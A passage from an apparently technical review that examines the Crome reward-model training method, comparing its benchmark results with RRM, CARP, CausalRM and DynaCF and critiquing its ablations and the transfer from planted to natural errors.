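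The source of the Safety gain is less clear. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that rewriting adds correct refusals to the training data, which would mean that much of the gain comes from the upgrade pairs. They used GPT-4.1 to pick out prompts that ask for something dangerous, then counted refusals. The refusal rate was 17.2% among the original preferred answers and 21.3% among the upgraded versions of the rejected ones. With standard deviations of 9.5 and 13.3 points, a difference of 4 points is weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out the refusal rate of the rejected answers before upgrading, which would show what the rewriting changed.

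Crome also lost ground in places. In the Bradley-Terry design, its Chat-Hard accuracy was 3.3 points below RRM's, a gap several times the variation between runs. The other two base models give a similar mixture:

| Base model and design | Plain | RRM | Crome | Crome minus RRM, Chat-Hard | Crome minus RRM, Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −3.1 | +7.0 |
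| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | −1.0 | +6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +4.3 | +9.9 |

Crome beat RRM on the overall average, on Safety and on Reasoning in all six combinations. It did worse on Chat-Hard in three and on Chat in five, though the Chat losses were at most 2.2 points. The headline gain of 5.3 points is near the top of the range. With Qwen2.5-7B in the pairwise design, the lead over RRM was only 1.1 points.

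The Chat-Hard losses may occur because Crome gives the reward model less training in detecting answers to the wrong question. Many of the rejected answers in Chat-Hard respond to a slightly different prompt. RRM trains on a cruder version of that contrast, while Crome's degraded answers nearly always stay on the subject.

### Which content the rewrites seem to teach

RewardBench 2, a harder successor from 2025, divides its prompts by the kind of content that matters. In most of its parts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the results for Crome and its baselines, with the number of prompts in each part.

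| Part | Prompts | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Math | 183 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 450 | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 102 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Average | | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |

Crome's lead comes from Factuality and Safety. The Factuality result is the best evidence in the paper that the reward model has become more sensitive to content, because RRM, which adds no planted errors, scores slightly below the plain model on Factuality. Crome got 45 more of the 475 Factuality prompts right than RRM, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

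The losses are less certain. On precise instruction following, Crome got 51 prompts right, against 54 for the plain model and 60 for RRM. On math it got 113, against 117 and 121. Differences this small could easily reverse in another run. But Crome clearly didn't improve on either task, although both depend on content rather than style.

The attributes that the rewriting model chooses may explain this. Srivastava and colleagues print the lists that the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced for ten UltraFeedback prompts. Seven lists include accuracy or correctness, and one includes following instructions. For a prompt requesting a 100-word article about learning JavaScript, Gemini listed clarity, concepts, resources, examples and relevance, none of which would lead to a rewrite that breaks the word limit. Precise instruction following tests constraints like this one, which a reward model trained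 on such rewrites would seldom have to check.

Crome did better than both baselines on one RewardBench prompt, which asks for a list of fruits to be put in alphabetical order. The list contains apples and oranges twice. Crome preferred the answer that kept the duplicates, while both baselines preferred one that dropped them. So Crome sometimes penalizes a small failure to follow instructions, but the RewardBench 2 scores suggest that it doesn't do so more often than the baselines.

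The math result may be compatible with the gain of 7.1 points on RewardBench's Reasoning part. That part is mostly code, and in its math items the format of the final answer shows which answer is the winner. A reward model could therefore gain on Reasoning without getting better at choosing the one sound solution out of four.

### Shorter right answers and altered inputs

Srivastava and colleagues tested for length bias on the RewardBench pairs whose right answer is shorter than the wrong one.

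| Right answer shorter by at least | Pairs | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 83.2 |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The baselines get slightly worse as the difference in length grows, and Crome does not. On the 1,105 pairs in the first row, Crome ranked about 160 more pairs correctly than RRM. Across the whole benchmark of 2,985 pairs, its lead is around 200, based on a rough calculation from the category scores. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM therefore comes from pairs where preferring the longer answer would be wrong.

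A refusal is usually much shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with, so some of this result is probably the Safety gain counted again. But the Safety lead over RRM is only about 92 pairs in all, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The paper doesn't give the separate figures for each category that would settle the question.

Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original data were not public. They report results for 23 kinds of alteration. In the pairwise design, average accuracy was 60.0% for the plain model, 64.7% for RRM and 72.7% for Crome. In the Bradley-Terry design, the figures were 61.5%, 65.7% and 69.8%.

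Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench varies widely between alterations. In the pairwise run that the paper plots in detail, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, by 9.1 points on average. Four of the alterations put a jailbreak in front of a dangerous request, and Crome led by 28, 50 and 51 points on three of those. Without the four jailbreaks, the average lead falls to about 4 points. The lead of 5.6 points on paraphrased text is more typical.

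When the alteration swapped the formats of right and wrong math solutions, Crome was 24.5 points more accurate than RRM, so it evidently relied less on the format of the final answer. Crome's largest loss to RRM, 31 points, came from an alteration that pastes the faulty program after the correct one and vice versa. The pasted code never runs, so the ranking should stay the same, but a model that has learned to look for errors might react to faulty code anyway. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, Crome was 20 points better than RRM on the same alteration.

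A reward model can also score high on altered items because it was more accurate to begin with. Srivastava and colleagues therefore measured the relative drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench. In the pairwise design, accuracy fell by 21.8% for the plain model, 21.5% for RRM and 19.8% for Crome. In the Bradley-Terry design, it fell by 19.8%, 20.8% and 18.8%. By this measure, Crome is only a little more robust than the plain model, and most of its lead on the altered items existed before the alterations.

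On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data, Crome did slightly worse than both baselines. In the pairwise design it scored 74.0%, against 74.6% for the plain model and 75.2% for RRM. A model that had stopped using style would probably lose a little accuracy on these pairs, because style helps predict their labels. Mislabeled rewrites could also cause a loss of this size. Either way, a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong model.

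### Selecting answers and training a language model

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models in use. In the first test, best-of-N selection, each reward model chose among Gemma-2-9B's answers to each RewardBench prompt. The pairwise model compared the first two answers, then the winner with the third, and so on. GPT-4 then compared the answers that the different reward models had chosen, under instructions to judge content and mostly ignore style.

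With 4 answers per prompt, Crome's choice won 28% of the comparisons against RRM's and lost 14%. With 32 answers, it won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties, many presumably because both reward models chose the same answer. Leaving out the ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons regardless of how many answers there were to choose from. The results against the plain model were almost identical.

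On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Crome chose correct answers more often than the baselines did. The paper only plots these results, which all lie between about 85% and 89%, so the gains are a few percentage points at most.

WildGuardTest measures safety with harmful prompts, some of them disguised, and with harmless prompts that a model should not refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

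| Answers per prompt | Attack success, plain | Attack success, RRM | Attack success, Crome | Harmless prompts refused, plain | Harmless prompts refused, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Crome's lead grows with N, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasize, but the attack success rate also rises with N for every reward model. Choosing the best of 32 answers with Crome gives more harmful answers than choosing the best of 2 with the plain model. So Crome, too, often scores a harmful answer above a refusal, and sampling more answers produces more such cases. Crome reduces the increase in attack success rate by about a quarter, which is a modest effect for a model that beats the plain one by 10 points on RewardBench's Safety part.

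They also trained Gemma-2-9B against each reward model. In each of three rounds, Gemma wrote four answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without reinforcement learning, was then used to update Gemma. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare the resulting model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. The comparison of reward models includes ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score.

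| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

Crome has the best length-controlled win rate, 3.7 points above RRM. RRM has the best raw win rate, partly because its answers are longer. Crome's answers are only 4% shorter than the plain reward model's and 85% longer than ODIN's, so its improvement comes mostly from better answers rather than shorter ones. ODIN's result shows that a method can lose a lot of quality by targeting only length.

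### Whether more data explains the gain

To allow for the resources Crome's rewriting takes, Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on 25% and 50% more than its usual 230,000 examples. They also trained Crome on fewer examples. Each result in the table comes from a single run in the pairwise design.

| Method | Training examples | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 230,000 | 82.5 | 63.9 |
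| RRM | 25% more | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| RRM | 50% more | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| Crome | 230,000 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Crome | 230,000 divided by 1.25 | 85.8 | 73.5 |
| Crome | 230,000 divided by 1.5 | 86.0 | 73.7 |

Extra data barely helped RRM. With a third less data, Crome lost about 2 points on RewardBench but stayed well ahead of RRM, and its reWordBench score did not fall. This is good evidence that the number of examples doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

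The runs don't rule out that text written by a strong language model helps whatever the rewrites change. Crome's training data includes many such answers, while all of RRM's answers come from the original dataset. In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues kept the rewriting procedure but replaced the content attributes with five fixed style attributes: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy was much lower than with the usual attributes, so rewritten text isn't enough by itself. But the experiment labels an answer as better when it has more of a style attribute, which teaches the bias Crome is meant to remove. A fairer test would use a fixed list of content attributes, such as correctness and completeness, for every prompt. That would show whether it matters that the rewriting model chooses new attributes for each prompt.

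### Whether Crome only copies the rewriting model

A small reward model might improve simply by learning the preferences of the larger model that wrote its training data. If so, the larger model should be the better judge. Srivastava and colleagues had both of their rewriting models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, judge the RewardBench pairs directly.

| Part | Plain reward model | Gemini as judge | Crome, Gemini's rewrites | Gemma 3 as judge | Crome, Gemma 3's rewrites |
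|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.2 | 93.6 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.4 | 69.1 | 72.7 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Safety | 76.1 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| Reasoning | 84.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Average | 80.6 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 |

Crome beats the rewriting model used as a judge in both cases, by 2.9 and 2.2 points, so it must be doing more than reproducing that model's judgments. Its leads on Chat-Hard and Reasoning are the most informative, because the plain reward model scores below Gemini on both. Its lead on Chat means little, because ordinary training on UltraFeedback is enough to beat both judges there.

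The safety results look more like copying. The plain model scores 76%, both judges score 86%, and the two Crome models score 87% and 84%. That pattern would fit Crome models that learned the rewriting model's standard for a safe answer and little beyond it.

The comparison is also limited because the judges had no lists of attributes or special prompting, while Gemini had both when it wrote the rewrites. A judge that first listed what mattered for each prompt might have scored higher. The paper doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to have Gemini label the original pairs and train an ordinary reward model on those labels. If that model did as well as Crome, the rewrites would be unnecessary.

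Srivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a language model may have knowledge that it fails to use when a task calls for it indirectly. Gemini has to consider which statements are true when it makes an answer less accurate, but it may not do so when it picks the better of two answers. On this account, the knowledge does come from the rewriting model, and Crome is a better way of extracting it.

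### Weaker rewrites and better data

The rewriting model's ability makes a large difference. When Gemma 3 27B wrote the answers instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench, and from roughly 8 points to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome's Chat-Hard accuracy was 68.8%, below RRM's 72.0%. These results support the preprint's view that imperfect rewrites are a limitation of the method, a point the ICLR version leaves out. They also suggest that a stronger rewriting model than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, might increase the gains.

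The original preference data matter at least as much. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20,000 prompts from a Skywork preference collection, which they chose because it produces stronger reward models than UltraFeedback does.

| Training data and method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (20,000), plain | 96.1 | 61.5 | 75.5 | 81.8 | 78.7 |
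| Skywork (20,000), plain | 93.6 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Skywork, RRM | 94.7 | 82.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, Crome | 96.0 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

Changing the dataset alone raised the plain model's average by 6.6 points, as much as Crome added on UltraFeedback. Crome still had the best score in three of the four parts and matched the plain UltraFeedback model on Chat. On reWordBench it scored 81.6%, against 79.7% for RRM and 76.4% for the plain model.

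But Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 1.8 points on RewardBench, and its lead on Safety fell from 12.4 points to 1.2. Much of its Safety gain on UltraFeedback therefore seems to come from filling a gap in that dataset. The Reasoning lead held up better, at 3.3 points. A developer who already has good preference data can more realistically expect a gain of about 2 points over RRM than the 5.3 reported in the abstract.

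### Related work by other groups in 2026

Every Crome result above comes from the team that designed the method. Lu and colleagues discuss Crome, but they compare their own method, CARP, with RRM and a plain reward model rather than with Crome. CARP measures how well a prompt's meaning can be recovered from an answer and adds that measure to the training loss. It raised Gemma-2-9B's average over the four RewardBench parts from 83.1% to 85.4%, with most of the gain in Chat-Hard and Reasoning. These figures can't be compared with Crome's, because the training data differ and the plain model scores almost 4 points higher than Crome's Bradley-Terry baseline.

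One test that compared CARP with a plain reward model would be useful for Crome, because its answer pairs differ mainly in relevance, the attribute on which Crome's Chat-Hard results are weakest. Each pair contains two lengthened versions of a good answer, one that stays on topic and one that drifts slightly off it. On prompts that ask for ordinary help, the plain reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while CARP preferred it 64% of the time.

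In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the reward model and keep the data the same. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only one part can affect the score, and training removes information about preferences from the other. They mainly compare CausalRM with a plain reward model and two other methods that work on the internal representation.

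Yang and colleagues also planted a style bias. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 11.4 points for the plain reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. Because the experimenters control the bias, this test measures invariance more directly than reWordBench does. Planting a phrase would also be a simple way to check how Crome handles a style attribute that its developers never listed.

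## Whether degradation pairs work better together with style-invariance pairs

Crome trains on content pairs (degradations and upgrades) and tie pairs. In an ablation, Srivastava and colleagues removed the tie pairs or replaced them with other kinds.

The results suggest that Crome's gains come mostly from the content pairs. Alone, these pairs account for about three quarters of its gain over a plain reward model on RewardBench. The tie pairs add about 2 points on RewardBench, almost all of them on Chat-Hard, and no measurable gain on reWordBench, the benchmark of altered inputs. The 2-point gain is uncertain because the versions with and without tie pairs may have trained on different amounts of data.

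### Five versions of Crome

All five versions use content pairs and build a pairwise reward model from Gemma-2-9B. They differ only in their tie pairs. The table gives invented examples of each kind of tie pair, based on the Mars question, where the better answer was "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, and Phobos orbits closer to the planet" and the worse one was "Mars has one moon."

| Version | Answers labeled equally good | Prompt |
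|---|---|---|
| Content pairs only | None | |
| Paraphrase ties | The better answer and "Mars has two moons, called Phobos and Deimos, and Phobos has the closer orbit" | Original |
| Matched-content ties | The better answer and "Mars has two moons. They are Phobos and Deimos. Phobos is closer" | Original |
| Unrelated-prompt ties (standard Crome) | The better answer and "Mars has one moon" | "How long should I boil an egg?" |
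| Mixture | Matched-content and unrelated-prompt ties in equal numbers | Both kinds |

Making a matched-content tie takes two requests to a language model. The model first lists how the two answers differ on each content attribute, ignoring how they are written. It then rewrites the worse answer to have the better one's content, changing nothing else. The only remaining difference should be the original difference in style.

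The same procedure can repair a degraded answer by having the model restore the attribute it damaged. The original and repaired answers are then labeled a tie. Any stock phrases the model introduced should remain after the repair, so the tie label discourages the reward model from scoring answers differently because of them.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in matched-content ties. The rewritten answer doesn't always match the content of the other answer, and restoring content also restores any style that depends on it. For example, if a degradation shortened an answer by deleting an explanation, putting the explanation back also restores the length, so training on the tie can't make the reward model ignore length.

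Crome's paraphrase ties are meant to vary style and keep content, but the printed instruction asks the model to paraphrase "while maintaining the style". The ties therefore vary little besides wording, and a reward model can't learn from them to ignore length or formatting. This makes Crome's paraphrase version a weak test of style invariance. *DARC* (2026) raises the same concern about a method that scores several rewrites of an answer to see how unstable a reward model is. Rewrites that keep the style may also keep the surface feature that the reward model overvalues, so DARC devotes half of its rewrites to removing such features.

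### What the tie pairs added

The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

| Version | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content pairs only | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Paraphrase ties | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Matched-content ties | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
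| Unrelated-prompt ties | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Mixture | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +4.6 | +11.3 |

The paper's bar charts use a different order, with unrelated-prompt ties second. The numbers are probably matched to the right versions, because each version's four category leads average to its overall lead.

Srivastava and colleagues write that every version with ties outperforms the version with content pairs only, but on both RewardBench and reWordBench, at least one of the four versions with ties scores lower than it. On the RewardBench average, the paraphrase and matched-content versions score 0.2 and 0.1 points lower, which is practically no difference. On reWordBench, standard Crome scores 1.1 points lower.

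Unrelated-prompt ties seem to help on Chat-Hard, where they turn a 7-point deficit into a small lead. The change is about 35 of the 456 pairs, which is large compared with the 0.4-point standard deviation in Chat-Hard accuracy over three runs of standard Crome. The other RewardBench categories barely change.

A likely explanation is that these ties make the reward model use the prompt, since only the prompt distinguishes a preference pair from a tie between the same two answers. That should help on Chat-Hard, which has many answers written for slightly different prompts. If this is right, much of the benefit comes from greater sensitivity to relevance, even though the ties are meant to teach the model to ignore style.

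The reWordBench results fit that reading. A reward model that had become less sensitive to style should do better on altered inputs, but standard Crome does no better than the version without ties. It may not do worse either. Srivastava and colleagues report standard Crome's lead over RRM as 8.1 points in the ablation and 9.1 in another plot, so a difference of about one point on this benchmark means little.

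By contrast, matched-content ties raise reWordBench accuracy by 3.3 points over content pairs alone. The RewardBench average is almost the same, so the gain doesn't come from a more accurate starting point. These are the only ties in the ablation that deliberately pair answers in different styles under the original prompt. The gain is the paper's best evidence that training on style differences adds some robustness that content pairs don't provide.

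They also lowered the Reasoning score by 2.5 points. Imperfect matching may be the reason. If the rewritten solution still contains a mistake, the tie label trains the reward model to score a wrong solution as highly as a right one. Srivastava and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The standard version uses unrelated-prompt ties because they give the highest RewardBench average. A developer who expects unusual inputs might reasonably prefer the mixture, which scores 0.8 points lower on RewardBench but 3.2 points higher on reWordBench.

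### Whether the versions had equal amounts of data

Srivastava and colleagues don't say how many pairs each version trained on. If they left out the ties without replacing them, the content-only version had less data than standard Crome. If half of the new pairs that survive filtering are ties, removing them would shrink the training set by about 36%.

The whole apparent benefit of the ties on RewardBench is about what one would expect from a larger training set. Standard Crome trained on a third less data scored 86.0% on RewardBench and 73.7% on reWordBench, about the same as the version trained only on content pairs (86.0% and 73.9%).

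The other versions count against this explanation, though not decisively. The paraphrase and matched-content versions also had extra pairs, and their RewardBench averages didn't rise. But they may have had few extra pairs. The baseline reward model would usually score an answer and a close paraphrase about equally, so Crome's filter would drop most such ties. If Srivastava and colleagues applied the filter here too, the paraphrase version may have trained on nearly the same data as the version without ties. Its scores are within 0.7 points of that version's in every column of the table.

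The Chat-Hard score of the run with less data would help show whether the ties themselves or the amount of data caused the Chat-Hard gain, but the paper reports only that run's averages. A score that stayed near 73% would suggest the ties were the cause, while a drop to about 65% would suggest it was the amount of data.

### The missing comparisons

A full test would train four reward models: one on the original pairs, one with content pairs added, one with ties added, and one with both added. The ablation omits the model with only ties added, so it can't show whether the ties need the content pairs to work.

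RRM is the nearest substitute. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues borrow the answers to two other randomly chosen prompts. Together with the prompt's own two answers, this gives six answers and 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original preference pair.
- Eight set one of the prompt's own answers against a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer wins. This applies even to the answer that annotators rejected, on the assumption that it is still an acceptable reply.
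- Six join two borrowed answers and are labeled as ties.

The eight mixed pairs weaken the link between style and winning. Suppose that annotators always preferred the longer answer. In two of the eight pairs, a preferred answer beats a borrowed rejected one, so the longer answer tends to win. In another two, a rejected answer beats a borrowed preferred one, so the shorter answer tends to win. The other four compare two preferred answers or two rejected ones, so neither is expected to be longer. Counting the original pair, the longer answer wins three of the five pairs where length is expected to differ, whereas without the mixed pairs it would win every time.

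In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 preference pairs and raised Gemma-2-9B's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with DPO on the improved reward model's judgments had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.5% for one trained on the original reward model's judgments.

The next table uses RRM in place of the missing version. The scores come from single runs on UltraFeedback, and those in the third row are calculated from the ablation's leads over RRM.

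| Added to the original pairs | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| RRM's borrowed answers | 72.0 | 73.8 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Content pairs | 65.0 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 73.9 |
| Content pairs and unrelated-prompt ties | 72.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 | 87.9 | 72.8 |

On the RewardBench average, RRM adds 1.9 points to the plain model, and unrelated-prompt ties add 1.9 points to a model trained on content pairs. The effects appear to be additive. This is because they improve different categories, with content pairs improving Safety and Reasoning, and borrowed answers and unrelated prompts improving Chat-Hard. On reWordBench, RRM adds nearly 5 points to the plain model, but ties add nothing to a model already trained on content pairs.

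RRM is an imperfect substitute because its eight mixed pairs train the reward model to recognize relevant answers directly. A version with ties alone might do worse on Chat-Hard than RRM.

Every version in the ablation includes both kinds of content pair, degradations and upgrades, so none of the results isolates the effect of degradation pairs. The upgrades may be essential, both to stop the reward model from learning to reject the rewriting model's prose and to supply refusals for the Safety gain. A version with degradations and ties but no upgrades would be the most informative addition to the ablation.

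Content pairs alone raise reWordBench accuracy by about 14 points. Some of this reflects higher accuracy before any alteration, but learning to use content may also make a reward model rely less on style. Lu and colleagues found something similar with CARP, which rewards relevance to the prompt and doesn't train on style differences. They lengthened answers to ordinary requests for help, then shortened the lengthened versions while keeping the content. A plain reward model's choices between the two lengths split about 75 to 25, while CARP's split 52 to 48.

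No published study of reward models appears to compare degradation pairs and style-invariance pairs, alone and together, with the amount of data held equal. The closest analogue comes from image-text retrieval, the task of matching pictures with captions. *RePair* (2026) reports an ablation with a fixed budget for synthetic data, in which the model needed altered examples that should still match as well as ones that should no longer match. This supports combining the two kinds of pair, but a retrieval model may depend more on examples with the same content than a reward model does, because it has to bring matching items together as well as separate mismatched ones.

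### Style attributes in place of content attributes

Srivastava and colleagues also did a relevant run in which they replaced the content attributes with five fixed style attributes, such as length and fluency.

The paper's plot shows differences of 4.6 points on the RewardBench average, 7.1 on Chat-Hard, 7.4 on Safety, 4.6 on Reasoning and −0.7 on Chat. The axis is labeled as accuracy relative to the plain reward model. But standard Crome leads the plain model by 7.3 points on average, so the differences make more sense as Crome's lead over the run with style attributes.

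On that reading, the style run scored about 83.3%, which is 2.7 points above the plain model and slightly above RRM. This is surprising for a method that rewards answers for having more of a style attribute. Fluency may explain part of the gain, since making an answer more fluent can make it better. If the run also included the unrelated-prompt ties, they could account for most of the gain, but Srivastava and colleagues don't say whether it did.

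The experiment is good evidence that content attributes matter, because replacing them removes more than half of Crome's gain. It provides little evidence about style invariance, because the style edits had preference labels. Labeling the same edits as ties would have tested whether teaching indifference to named style attributes helps, and whether Crome is worse for not naming them.

### Methods that work only on style

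Other researchers have tried to reduce style bias without training on answers whose content was made worse. Their results show how much style training can achieve alone, and some of its risks.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the biases in existing reward models and then tried to correct them. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the preference labels unchanged. These pairs cover a case that degradation pairs don't, in which the worse answer has the more impressive style.

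They fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,500 of these pairs, sometimes with some ordinary pairs mixed in. The table shows the change in how often the models preferred the answer with the exaggerated feature and how often they disagreed with the human majority.

| Feature | Change in preference for it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
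| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Vagueness is also arguably a content attribute, since a vague answer tells the reader less.

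The results for lists and sycophancy suggest overcorrection. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers somewhat less often than people did. Training on the new pairs still reduced both preferences. A preference label against a style keeps lowering the model's preference for it after the bias is gone, whereas a tie label stops changing the scores once they are equal. This is a good reason to use ties for style, at least when people have no strong view of the feature.

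Correcting several biases at once also worked. After training on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9 points.

*DynaCF* uses style rewrites without giving them labels of any kind. Liu, Miao and colleagues apply simple rules to the chosen answer in each preference pair to neutralize features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. During training, they check how much these changes affect the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. A pair whose lead depends heavily on style then counts for less:

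weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for any rewrite that makes the rejected answer win. If two rewrites change the lead by 0.3 and 0.5 points and neither reverses the ranking, s is 0.4 and the pair gets 60% of its usual weight.

The table shows the effect on RM-Bench, the benchmark that combines content errors with changes of style. The training data was HelpSteer3, another preference dataset.

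| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

The smaller model's accuracy on Hard rises by a substantial 8.7 points, but only to the level of guessing. The Normal score also rises, even though the styles match in those comparisons. So a reward model can become more sensitive to content when it trains less on pairs where style could explain the preference. This agrees with the toy model, in which ordinary pairs supply the content signal once something else has removed the weight on style.

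The improvement is uneven across subjects. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose by 8.2 points on Safety and 5.7 on Chat, but by only 1.9 on Math and 0.8 on Code. Reducing the influence of style apparently does little to help a reward model find mistakes in proofs or programs. Planted errors might help more there, but the DynaCF experiments didn't include them.

The DynaCF results make it more plausible that Crome's filter discards ties that would have been useful later in training. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on Hard fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Calculating them once after a short warmup gave 40.2%. Only repeated updates helped, because different pairs depend on style at different points in training. Crome also selects its ties only once, although its baseline has finished training by then.

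### Why the gains can't be ranked

Crome's 7-point gain on RewardBench isn't directly comparable to DynaCF's 2.3-point gain with Qwen3-4B or its 8.7-point gain on RM-Bench Hard. The methods start from different language models and preference data, and their developers report different tests. Srivastava and colleagues don't report RM-Bench results for Crome. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models that were already trained, while the others trained new ones.

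Several groups have run RRM, and their results show how much such differences matter. With Gemma-2-2B, RRM beat the plain reward model on RewardBench by 12.5 points in Srivastava and colleagues' pairwise design and by 1.4 points in their Bradley-Terry design. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, which used other data and a different penalty for ties, both models averaged about 75.5%. The variation between these runs of RRM is larger than most of the differences between methods.

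A direct test would be affordable. Srivastava and colleagues estimate a cost of $300 per reward model, so training each of the four versions in a full comparison three times, on equal amounts of data, would cost about $3,600, plus the cost of rewriting the answers. Adding a fifth version with degradations and ties but no upgrades would raise the training cost to about $4,500.

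## Whether sensitivity to planted errors carries over to natural errors

Degradation pairs train a reward model on planted errors, which a language model puts in on request. In use, the reward model has to catch natural errors, which language models make unprompted. The worry that the first skill may not bring the second rests on this argument:

1. Planted errors differ from natural ones in recognizable ways.
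2. A reward model can learn to react to those differences instead of to the errors themselves.
3. High accuracy on planted errors therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on natural ones.

The evidence for the first premise is good. The second held for small classifiers trained on crude or repetitive edits, but training on planted errors helped with natural ones in two experiments with larger models. No published study seems to have tested this directly by measuring a reward model's accuracy on both kinds of error before and after training on degradation pairs.

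### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort the test sets for hallucination detectors by where the errors come from. Natural sets contain mistakes that models make on ordinary tasks, and synthetic sets contain errors that a person or program put in. Intermediate sets contain genuine mistakes that models make under conditions that make them likely, for example when the developers withhold a document the model needs. They warn that good performance on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones, because a synthetic set reflects the procedure that created it.

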